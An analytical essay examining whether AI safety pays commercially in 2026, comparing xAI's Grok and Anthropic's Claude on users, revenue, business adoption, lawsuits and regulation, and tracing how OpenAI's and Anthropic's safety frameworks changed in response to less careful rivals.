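Disgust has the least support of these explanations. The outcry was loudest in January, when Grok gained users, and people left in large numbers only after most of the coverage had passed. A fall in the proportion of women among Grok's users would have been some evidence of disgust, but Kantrowitz gives only a six-month average, which can't show a change. The scandal may also have damaged Grok's reputation so badly that people left as soon as a good alternative appeared. Weak safeguards would then have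 hurt Grok commercially, but the usage figures would look the same as if people had left only because Claude was better.

X may have lost some advertisers because of the scandal. Its advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to WIRED's report *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX called the drop a temporary effect of rebuilding its tools for advertisers. Subscription revenue from Grok and X kept rising over the same months.

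### What SpaceX set aside for lawsuits

To sell shares to the public, SpaceX had to describe the legal risks it had taken on with xAI. It disclosed in May 2026 that, as of December 2025, it had reserved $530 million for potential litigation losses. WIRED reports that some of this could be for complaints about Grok's sexualised images, but the reserve covered lawsuits against the whole company. Most of the images also appeared after December, although SpaceX may have revised its year-end estimate before it filed.

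The reserve was smaller by the summer, when SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company put it at $354 million for losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) mentions privacy claims, patent disputes and content moderation among the company's legal problems, as well as the sexualised images. SpaceX may have settled some cases since December or decided that others would cost less.

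Even if the entire $354 million reserve were for Grok's images, it would equal about a ninth of the $3.2 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, earned in 2025. That would be a serious but bearable expense for a company of SpaceX's size. The final cost could be higher, because such a reserve excludes losses that a company cannot yet estimate, which may include fines from regulators that have not yet ruled.

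SpaceX also warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to lawsuits, enforcement, damage to its reputation and "user or advertiser backlash", and could limit where it sells its products. Companies list many risks in disclosures to investors that never materialise, because the law requires them to be thorough. But SpaceX acknowledged "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past".

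SpaceX still valued xAI at $250 billion when it bought the company in February, a few weeks after the scandal. Musk ran both companies, so the price is weak evidence of how independent investors saw the scandal. In May, a group of nonprofits warned that xAI's safety record could become a liability for shareholders.

### The regulatory cases

The main cases were still open in late 2026. The details for France come from an April Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

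| Place | What the authorities are examining | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Whether X broke its duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act | In October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had complied; no provisional finding |
| European Union | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, under the Digital Services Act | No decision by 3 December |
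| France | Criminal allegations that include complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material | Musk ignored a summons from prosecutors in April |
| United States | An investigation in California; class actions against xAI | Still under way when SpaceX filed in May; further legal action by September |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment firms withdraw from a service, or to have it blocked in Britain. Nine months after opening its investigation, it had used none of these powers against X over the images.

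The European case concerns safety documentation as well as the images. The Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A fine on these grounds would make it expensive to launch an AI feature without assessing it, whereas releasing Grok 4 without a system card led to no such expense. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading verification badges and other transparency failures unrelated to Grok's images.

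Regulators can change a product even when a case moves slowly. Ofcom could not investigate how people made images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots, but xAI restricted the service after Ofcom approached it. By October, xAI had stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools, and its companions no longer held sexually explicit conversations with British users. xAI therefore gave up some of its apparently most popular content in Britain because of a regulator, when no drop in demand had led it to do so in the preceding months.

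These gains apply only in some countries. xAI says it blocks sexualised images of real people where they are illegal, according to the April Reuters story by Satter, Wang and Dastin. The safeguard therefore depends on where the user is, even though the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, extends the area in which xAI has to block such images.

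American courts could produce a broader standard. Vergnolle cites a complaint against xAI claiming that it failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". If a court accepted that argument, it would judge xAI's liability against the ordinary practice of xAI's competitors. A company whose safeguards fell behind its rivals' could then owe damages to the people it harmed, even if its customers were happy.

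## xAI and Anthropic in 2026 compared by users, revenue and business customers

SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both published detailed accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November. The accounts make it possible to compare xAI with a company that has the opposite reputation for safety. If customers reward safer products, Anthropic should have outgrown xAI, especially among businesses, which Amodei expected to care more about safety than consumers do. Anthropic did outgrow xAI by a wide margin, but Claude was also better than Grok at the work businesses pay for, and most of the available evidence about customers' reasons suggests they chose it for that.

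### Grok's users and subscribers

Grok's audience grew despite the image scandal of January. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that Grok's AI features had 89 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and 117 million in March 2026, an increase of 31%. The count covers X as well as Grok's own app, so it probably includes people who only ask Grok about a post now and then. It is therefore a much looser measure than Grok's share of daily users in the United States, which peaked at about 15% early in the year.

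Few of Grok's users paid for it. The trade publication Social Media Today reports from SpaceX's filing that 1.9 million people subscribed to one of the three SuperGrok plans and 4.4 million to X's Premium plans. In the *Fortune* article *Top analyst*, Osmonbekov (2026) calculates that 1.6% of Grok's users paid, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's in 2025.

This comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because some X subscriptions include better access to Grok. Counting all 6.3 million subscribers would raise the share to 5.4%, about the same as ChatGPT's. The true figure must lie in between, since many people pay X for other things.

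SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. The segment also includes X, so the $3.2 billion is not all Grok's revenue, though news reports sometimes treat it that way. According to Social Media Today, X sold $1.8 billion of advertising that year. That leaves about $1.4 billion for the rest of the segment, while Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* implies $1.25 billion.

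Even this remainder includes X's own subscriptions. If all 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers paid $30 a month, the price of the plan with AI companions in 2025, they would bring in about $680 million a year. This estimate is rough because the Lite and Heavy plans have different prices and xAI also sells Grok to developers.

### Revenue, losses and a very large customer

Anthropic earned $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The table compares its results with those of SpaceX's AI segment. The other figures come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* (which relays a Wall Street Journal report on the first quarter), The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and UA.News' *Musk says Grok Bot costs are too high*.

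| Period | SpaceX's AI segment: revenue | SpaceX's AI segment: operating result | Anthropic: revenue | Anthropic: operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion | $4.8 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion, calculated from later results |
| July to September 2026 | $7.6 billion | Profit of $0.4 billion | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

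Anthropic's operating results are a better guide than its net loss, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) puts at $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss involved no cash payment. Anthropic had raised money through notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

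In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost six times that of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X's advertising. By the third quarter it was just over twice as large, and SpaceX's segment was making an operating profit while Anthropic was not. These totals alone do not show that Grok was catching up, because the segment's revenue does not come only from Grok.

But much of the segment's growth came from renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It expected all of the capacity to be available in December 2026, and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then. One month's payment would be nearly as much as SpaceX's AI segment earned in all of 2025.

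Under this arrangement, some of the money that companies pay Anthropic for Claude goes to xAI's owner, SpaceX, which can spend it on Grok. SpaceX therefore gains from Anthropic's growth whether or not it makes Grok any safer. This is awkward for the race to the top, in which a safety leader's success is supposed to cost its rivals money. Musk told analysts that SpaceX wanted to divide its computing resources evenly between its own AI products and outside customers.

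### What businesses bought

Far fewer businesses have bought Grok than Claude. Osmonbekov reports that business adoption in mid-2026 was 3% for xAI's products and 40% each for Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These figures come from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks which AI products its customers pay for.

According to Financial Express, Anthropic's prospectus shows that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from enterprises.

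Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Their reasons for choosing Claude matter as much to Anthropic's finances as those of many thousands of smaller customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some large customers could spend less or leave.

OpenAI's 40% makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's lead over xAI to safety. Few people considered OpenAI the safety leader, yet as many of Ramp's customers paid for its products as for Anthropic's. Businesses may have a minimum safety standard that OpenAI meets and xAI does not. That would put some pressure on xAI, but only to become as careful as OpenAI, and it would give OpenAI no reason to match Anthropic.

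### Why they bought it

Ramp's figures show which products companies pay for, but not why. The analysts in Osmonbekov's article explain Grok's poor showing without mentioning safety. Keith Snyder, who covers SpaceX's shares at the research firm CFRA, thinks Grok is behind its rivals in "the complexity and the sophistication of the model itself". Kyle Poyar, a former venture capital partner, says people need to use Grok at least weekly for valuable tasks before they will pay for it, and that Anthropic has been better at creating such uses. Evan Bailyn, who studies sales to businesses, considers Grok a pleasant addition to X that gives people little incentive to upgrade.

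Analysts can overlook things that matter to a purchasing department, so their silence about safety is only moderate evidence. It also helps to distinguish safeguards against misuse from four other qualities that salespeople often mention with them.

| Quality | Who benefits most | Evidence that it affected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and other abilities | The buyer | Figma and Microsoft gave this kind of reason for choosing Claude; Snyder thinks Grok is behind |
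| Reliability | The buyer | Anthropic's former head of sales said customers ask about it |
| Security of data and agents | The buyer | Salesforce's customers felt that Claude was more secure |
| Price | The buyer | Claude costs more than many rivals, so this should have hurt Anthropic |
| Safeguards against misuse | Mostly other people | Microsoft warns buyers that Grok 4 does worse, but has published nothing on how many chose another model |

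Model ability probably explains the most, partly because of how Anthropic charges. Most of its customers pay by usage, and a programmer whose AI agent works all afternoon uses far more than an office worker who asks a few questions. A lead in coding therefore brings in a lot of revenue from relatively few people. xAI, by contrast, has sold Grok mainly through monthly subscriptions.

The analysts give security too little weight. Part of xAI's disadvantage with businesses may come from weak safeguards, since hijacked agents harm the companies that use them and xAI admitted that earlier versions of Grok were vulnerable. Neither Ramp nor Anthropic has published figures showing how large this part is.

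The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether sales depended more on safety or on ability. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. Users had disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's more powerful models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed them. The blogger also mentions problems with the data-retention terms of Fable, another Anthropic model, and claims that customers use AI less in the summer.

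If businesses had chosen Claude mainly for its safety, a few disappointing versions of Opus should have mattered less. But this test has weaknesses. Astra came out in September, so it could have affected only the last weeks of the quarter. Anthropic's safety reputation was not constant either, since its prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI systems acting in unintended ways. And growth of 47% in three months is slow only compared with Anthropic's own earlier growth.

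### Claude's rise in the app stores

The newsletter Big Technology reports Apptopia's estimates that Claude's share of daily users rose from 1.4% in January 2026 to 14.9% in September, while ChatGPT's fell from 41.8% to 30.7%. Claude's downloads in the United States rose and then partly fell back.

| Month in 2026 | Claude's downloads in the United States |
|---|---|
| January | About 670,000 |
| March | 7.42 million |
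| September | 3.26 million |

The March peak and Claude's first place in Apple's App Store both came soon after Anthropic quarrelled with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to *Anthropic files for IPO* in Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration wanted the company to remove its guardrails, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk when it refused. OpenAI made a defence deal.

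Sensor Tower and Apptopia, which track app stores, both attribute the surge partly to marketing but disagree about the other cause. Sensor Tower credits OpenAI's defence deal along with advertising. Apptopia credits improvements to Claude along with install campaigns, which are adverts that send people straight to an app's download page.

Sensor Tower's explanation fits the beginning of the surge better, because products usually improve gradually, while Claude's downloads increased elevenfold in two months. Advertising could explain some of that increase, but a campaign is unlikely to have peaked by chance in the same few days as the quarrel.

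Apptopia's explanation fits the following months better. In September, Claude still had almost five times as many downloads as in January. People who opened the app spent an average of 27 minutes a day in it, more than in Grok or ChatGPT. Anger at OpenAI may have led people to try Claude, but it hardly explains why they were using it so much six months later.

Politics is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's business growth. Similarweb estimates business use by counting visits to the pages where employees sign in through their company's account, and these visits roughly quadrupled for Claude after March. An employer that pays for coding help by the token has little reason to choose its engineers' model because of a boycott.

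Most ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude seem to have kept using ChatGPT, though less than before. Apptopia estimates that they spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT during the month after they downloaded Claude. Download figures are a less direct measure of switching. From January to March, Claude's monthly downloads rose by 6.75 million and those of all AI apps together rose by 6.46 million, so the other apps' combined downloads fell by only about 290,000. But most people who left ChatGPT already had it on their phones, so their switch would have appeared only as a new download of Claude.

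If Sensor Tower is right about March, the episode is the best evidence so far that consumers will punish an AI company for accepting what a stricter rival refused. It is weaker evidence that they reward safety in general. xAI also supplied the military, but neither firm mentioned anger at xAI in its explanation. And Anthropic loosened its own safety framework in February, weeks before millions of people installed Claude.

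### What the quarrel cost Anthropic

The Defense Department is also a customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. Its reaction is the clearest case in 2026 of a buyer penalising the safety leader for being strict. The penalty went beyond one contract, because the label "supply chain risk" marks a supplier that the government considers a danger to its own systems and can discourage defence contractors from using Claude. The Commerce Department had separately restricted exports of two Anthropic models and lifted those limits in late June, according to a Politico report relayed by Newsbeast's Greek article *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

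Anthropic has not published the value of the government business it lost. Its July 2025 Defense Department contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.2% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. Lost sales to contractors and foreign customers could have been larger. Even so, Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times its level a year earlier, although the export limits were in force for at least part of the quarter.

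In its prospectus, Anthropic still treated the government as a serious commercial risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company listed lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation among the possible consequences. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about government policy. Anthropic's case is unusual because the Pentagon has already called it a supply chain risk.

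Consumers thus rewarded Anthropic for its limits on military use, while the government punished it. Anthropic gained millions of downloads, but most people who install a chatbot never pay for it. The government is a single buyer with large budgets, and it can also restrict a company's exports. A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic's limits would have seen both the publicity and the punishment within the same few weeks.

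### Grok Bot as counter-evidence

xAI's new agent is the best evidence from 2026 that a poor safety reputation need not keep business customers away. Grok Bot, which has no free version, entered public testing in August, seven months after the image scandal. UA.News reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice as many as in September. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said business use was growing fastest, for work in IT, sales, marketing and engineering.

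A hijacked agent would put these customers' own email at risk, and many of them bought an xAI product anyway.

The word "paid" somewhat overstates the demand. According to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early, Elon Musk explains what happened* (2026), Grok Bot comes with X subscriptions at about $30, $100 and $200 a month and with some plans for Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. People already paying for one of these could try it at no extra cost, and the 800,000 users may include many of them.

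Grok Bot was also cheap for what it did. On 1 November, Musk told a customer who had used up a week's allowance with four days left that the cost of serving the product "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Other subscribers complained that they had reached their limits unexpectedly early. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, so serving a heavy user can easily cost more than a flat monthly fee. Some of the autumn's growth was probably due to this underpricing, and how much will become clear once prices rise or limits tighten.

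Grok Bot is still small beside Anthropic's business. If all 800,000 users paid $30 a month, they would bring in $288 million a year, and if they all paid $200, they would bring in $1.9 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, so Grok Bot would earn between 0.4% and 3% as much, even if xAI credited all of that subscription revenue to it. Still, Grok Bot shows that xAI can find business customers quickly when it has a product they want, which supports the view that Grok's 3% adoption in the summer had more to do with its abilities than with its safety record.

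### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A prospectus is useful evidence of the commercial value of safety because a company can be sued for misleading investors in one. Anthropic's devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In coverage of the filing, Anthropic mostly describes safety failures as a threat to its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that managing AI risks poorly could damage the company's brand and financial results.

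This is weaker than Clark's "essential bet" that safer technology makes more money. Any AI company could cite protecting its brand from scandal as a reason to avoid disasters. The press accounts give no estimate of the sales that safety has won, but this is weak evidence against that bet, because a claim that safety wins customers would belong outside the risk section.

Anthropic was more specific about how its views on safety could cost it money. Newsbeast reports that the company told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, visa problems for employees and unfavourable treatment when governments buy AI. Anthropic had already experienced some of this hostility.

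Slower development could cost Anthropic much more. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as saying that it would slow development of its most advanced models only as part of an industry-wide effort. thezvi also concludes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That expectation would give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to hurry. CBS News adds that Anthropic acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards.

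Amodei made a firmer promise on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. Outside shareholders would have trouble forcing him to bend, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which it would still owe if a long delay reduced its revenue.

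Investors readily accepted these terms, paying $83 a share, more than Anthropic had first asked. The price rose to $111.50 when trading opened. Investors had been almost as keen on SpaceX in June, despite the company's warnings about Grok's "Spicy" mode. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and SpaceX raised $75 billion. The comparison is weak evidence of how investors value AI safety, since SpaceX also owns a profitable satellite business and conducts most of the world's rocket launches.

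Among other risks, Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the AI industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit. That risk bears directly on the race to the top.

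## How other AI companies changed their own safety rules

The last premise of the race to the top is that a company with weaker safety standards will raise them to match a stricter rival. DeepSeek and xAI published more about safety over time, but pressure from journal referees, critics and lawmakers explains this better than a loss of customers does. OpenAI and Anthropic are a better test because they had written safety rules before DeepSeek or xAI became popular, so later changes to those rules show whether the companies became stricter or looser.

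OpenAI and other companies tightened their rules by copying some of Anthropic's practices, but OpenAI and Anthropic also each wrote into their rules that they could do less if a rival was less careful. Neither company attributed any of these changes to customers leaving for a safer product.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework on 15 April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

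OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets narrower terms than this sentence suggests. OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has a "High" level and a more dangerous "Critical" level. For example, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The clause applies only if another leading developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and it lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards only in the same area.

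OpenAI must also meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

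OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, 100 people want help with a weapon and OpenAI's filters would stop 95 of them. If 80 of those 95 can get help from a rival, the filters keep only 15 people from getting it. Removing the filters would then do less damage than before, but those 15 people would get help, so the second condition should rule out most changes. The argument is strongest when the rival's model has open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

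The conditions have two weaknesses. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and the fourth condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to its rival's. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be "more protective" with very few. If every company adopted such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI wrote that it dropped this requirement because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. That reason was unrelated to rivals. OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings, so the Medium rating it had given o3-mini for autonomy in January no longer existed.

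OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and it would have to announce doing so. The release of R1 could hardly have justified using it. OpenAI wrote in the same framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and hacking. R1 only roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released the year before.

Grok 4 was a more plausible trigger, because it scored at expert level in virology and its model card came out late. But OpenAI became stricter that summer. Anthropic (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as an example of a model with filters against bioweapons similar to Anthropic's own.

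Rivals' weak safeguards could also make OpenAI more likely to launch a model, even if it never invokes the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for launch. Its assessment takes into account "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes what rivals have disclosed about their safeguards. This influence would be less visible because OpenAI does not have to announce that it has lowered a requirement. Outsiders might still find out, since OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its deployment decisions.

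### What Anthropic dropped and kept in 2026

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model became too dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains what replaced that commitment.

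| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by foreign states | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
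| Safeguards for future models | Set for two levels of capability ahead | Set for the next level only |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | No public list | A public "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |

Anthropic weakened its promise to add stronger safeguards later, when they would probably cost more, but it did not remove any safeguard already in use.

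An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains how competitors affect the company's decisions. The rules on delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
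| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to equal it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The last promise makes it Anthropic's policy to match a competitor's stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund call this a valuable addition and hope other companies will copy it. But it applies only to safeguards that Anthropic can afford as easily as the competitor can, and expensive safeguards are the hardest to match.

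Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strict requirements, which it could relax if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker requirements and will tighten them only if competitors tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax its safety rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this permission to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic, the safety leader, had therefore given itself permission to lower its safeguards to match a competitor's six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, since it cites Anthropic's policy elsewhere in its own framework.

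### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. It argued in the policy that if one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic described three practical difficulties with the old one. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might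 be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to understate danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to add very expensive safeguards or stop work. A company may be more willing to report a danger if it loses less by doing so.

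These are serious arguments, but hard to separate from commercial ones. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses sales as well as influence over safety research, and Anthropic had already held back the first Claude at great commercial cost. Semafor relays an executive's remark to *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", which someone worried only about market share could also have said.

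The policy appeared during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which raised the suspicion that it was a concession. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who denied that the timing was connected to the dispute. The denial is believable because work on the revision had begun about a year earlier, and the new policy did not remove the limits on military use that the Pentagon disliked.

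Critics objected more to the broken promise than to its timing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had gone back on its commitments, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He thinks the companies created the race themselves by stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

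Williams and Freund were more forgiving because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a strong public signal of danger, and disclosing the danger in a report while selling the model would not get the same reaction. They also noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, since independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

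Many AI companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. One concern is that they will now drop their own promises to pause without adopting the Risk Reports that Anthropic added in exchange. Anthropic's example would then have lowered standards instead of encouraging a race to the top.

Anthropic has kept the new approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and still contained the appendix on competitors.

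### Whether DeepSeek or xAI caused these changes

OpenAI does not name DeepSeek or xAI in its clause or announcement, and Anthropic does not name either company in version 3.0 or its explanation of it. The evidence that DeepSeek and xAI influenced these changes is therefore limited to timing and hints.

DeepSeek may have influenced OpenAI's clause. OpenAI wrote it soon after R1 had shown that a company with little published safety work could nearly match OpenAI's best models. When OpenAI explained why it was updating the framework, it mentioned a growing number of companies with advanced models and "a world of continual frontier AI proliferation". DeepSeek fits that description well, but so do several other companies.

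The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It gave itself more room to relax its safety rules in October 2024, before R1 or Grok 4 existed, so neither model can have caused that change. Work on version 3.0 of its policy began within weeks of R1's launch, which may be a coincidence. At least one supporter of the new policy inside Anthropic believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, but did not name them.

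Anthropic's new policy gives careless rivals a good deal of influence. Anthropic promises to delay until its safeguards match its competitors' only if every competitor with highly capable models has strong safeguards, so a single careless company near the frontier cancels that promise. Such a company also cancels the promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead, because Anthropic would no longer be ahead.

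DeepSeek's models may be too far behind the leading American ones for it to count as a competitor that will "soon" catch up, though Anthropic doesn't define "soon". xAI could count as one if its models improve enough.

Anthropic reasoned in 2026 that a less careful company could put pressure on a safer one just by being close behind it technically. By this reasoning, such a company could affect Anthropic's safety practice without winning any of its customers.

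### How safety frameworks spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that AI companies match competitors' stricter safety rules. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025, when xAI also published its first draft.

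In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Amodei also attributes the spread to imitation, saying that employees at rival companies used Anthropic's example to win internal arguments.

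The companies' safety frameworks contain some direct evidence of imitation. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, it acknowledges that Meta's framework, published 17 months after Anthropic's, helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track, so companies also copy rivals other than the safety leader.

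Government pressure explains the timing of these frameworks better than Anthropic's success does. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Meta and xAI both published theirs that month. Google DeepMind had published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. A company responding only to Anthropic's success would have had no particular reason to publish around the time of a summit.

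A third explanation is that the companies drew on a common source. The research organisation METR helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and promoted it to AI companies. OpenAI might therefore have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing. OpenAI's framework came out only three months after Anthropic's, so work on it may already have been under way.

These explanations are compatible. Imitation explains the contents of the policies well, and the summit deadline explains when the latecomers published. For OpenAI's first framework, Anthropic's influence is nearly impossible to separate from METR's. None of these explanations depends on customer demand. Banks and hospitals may have asked their suppliers for safety policies, but neither Anthropic nor its critics give that as a reason why the policies spread.

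Frameworks are also easy to copy. A small team can write one in some months, and xAI showed that a company can set thresholds so lenient that they would rarely delay a launch. A promise to stop work is a far greater burden, and Anthropic withdrew its own before any rival's practice had forced it to. This suggests that companies readily adopt a rival's stricter safety practices when the burden is small.

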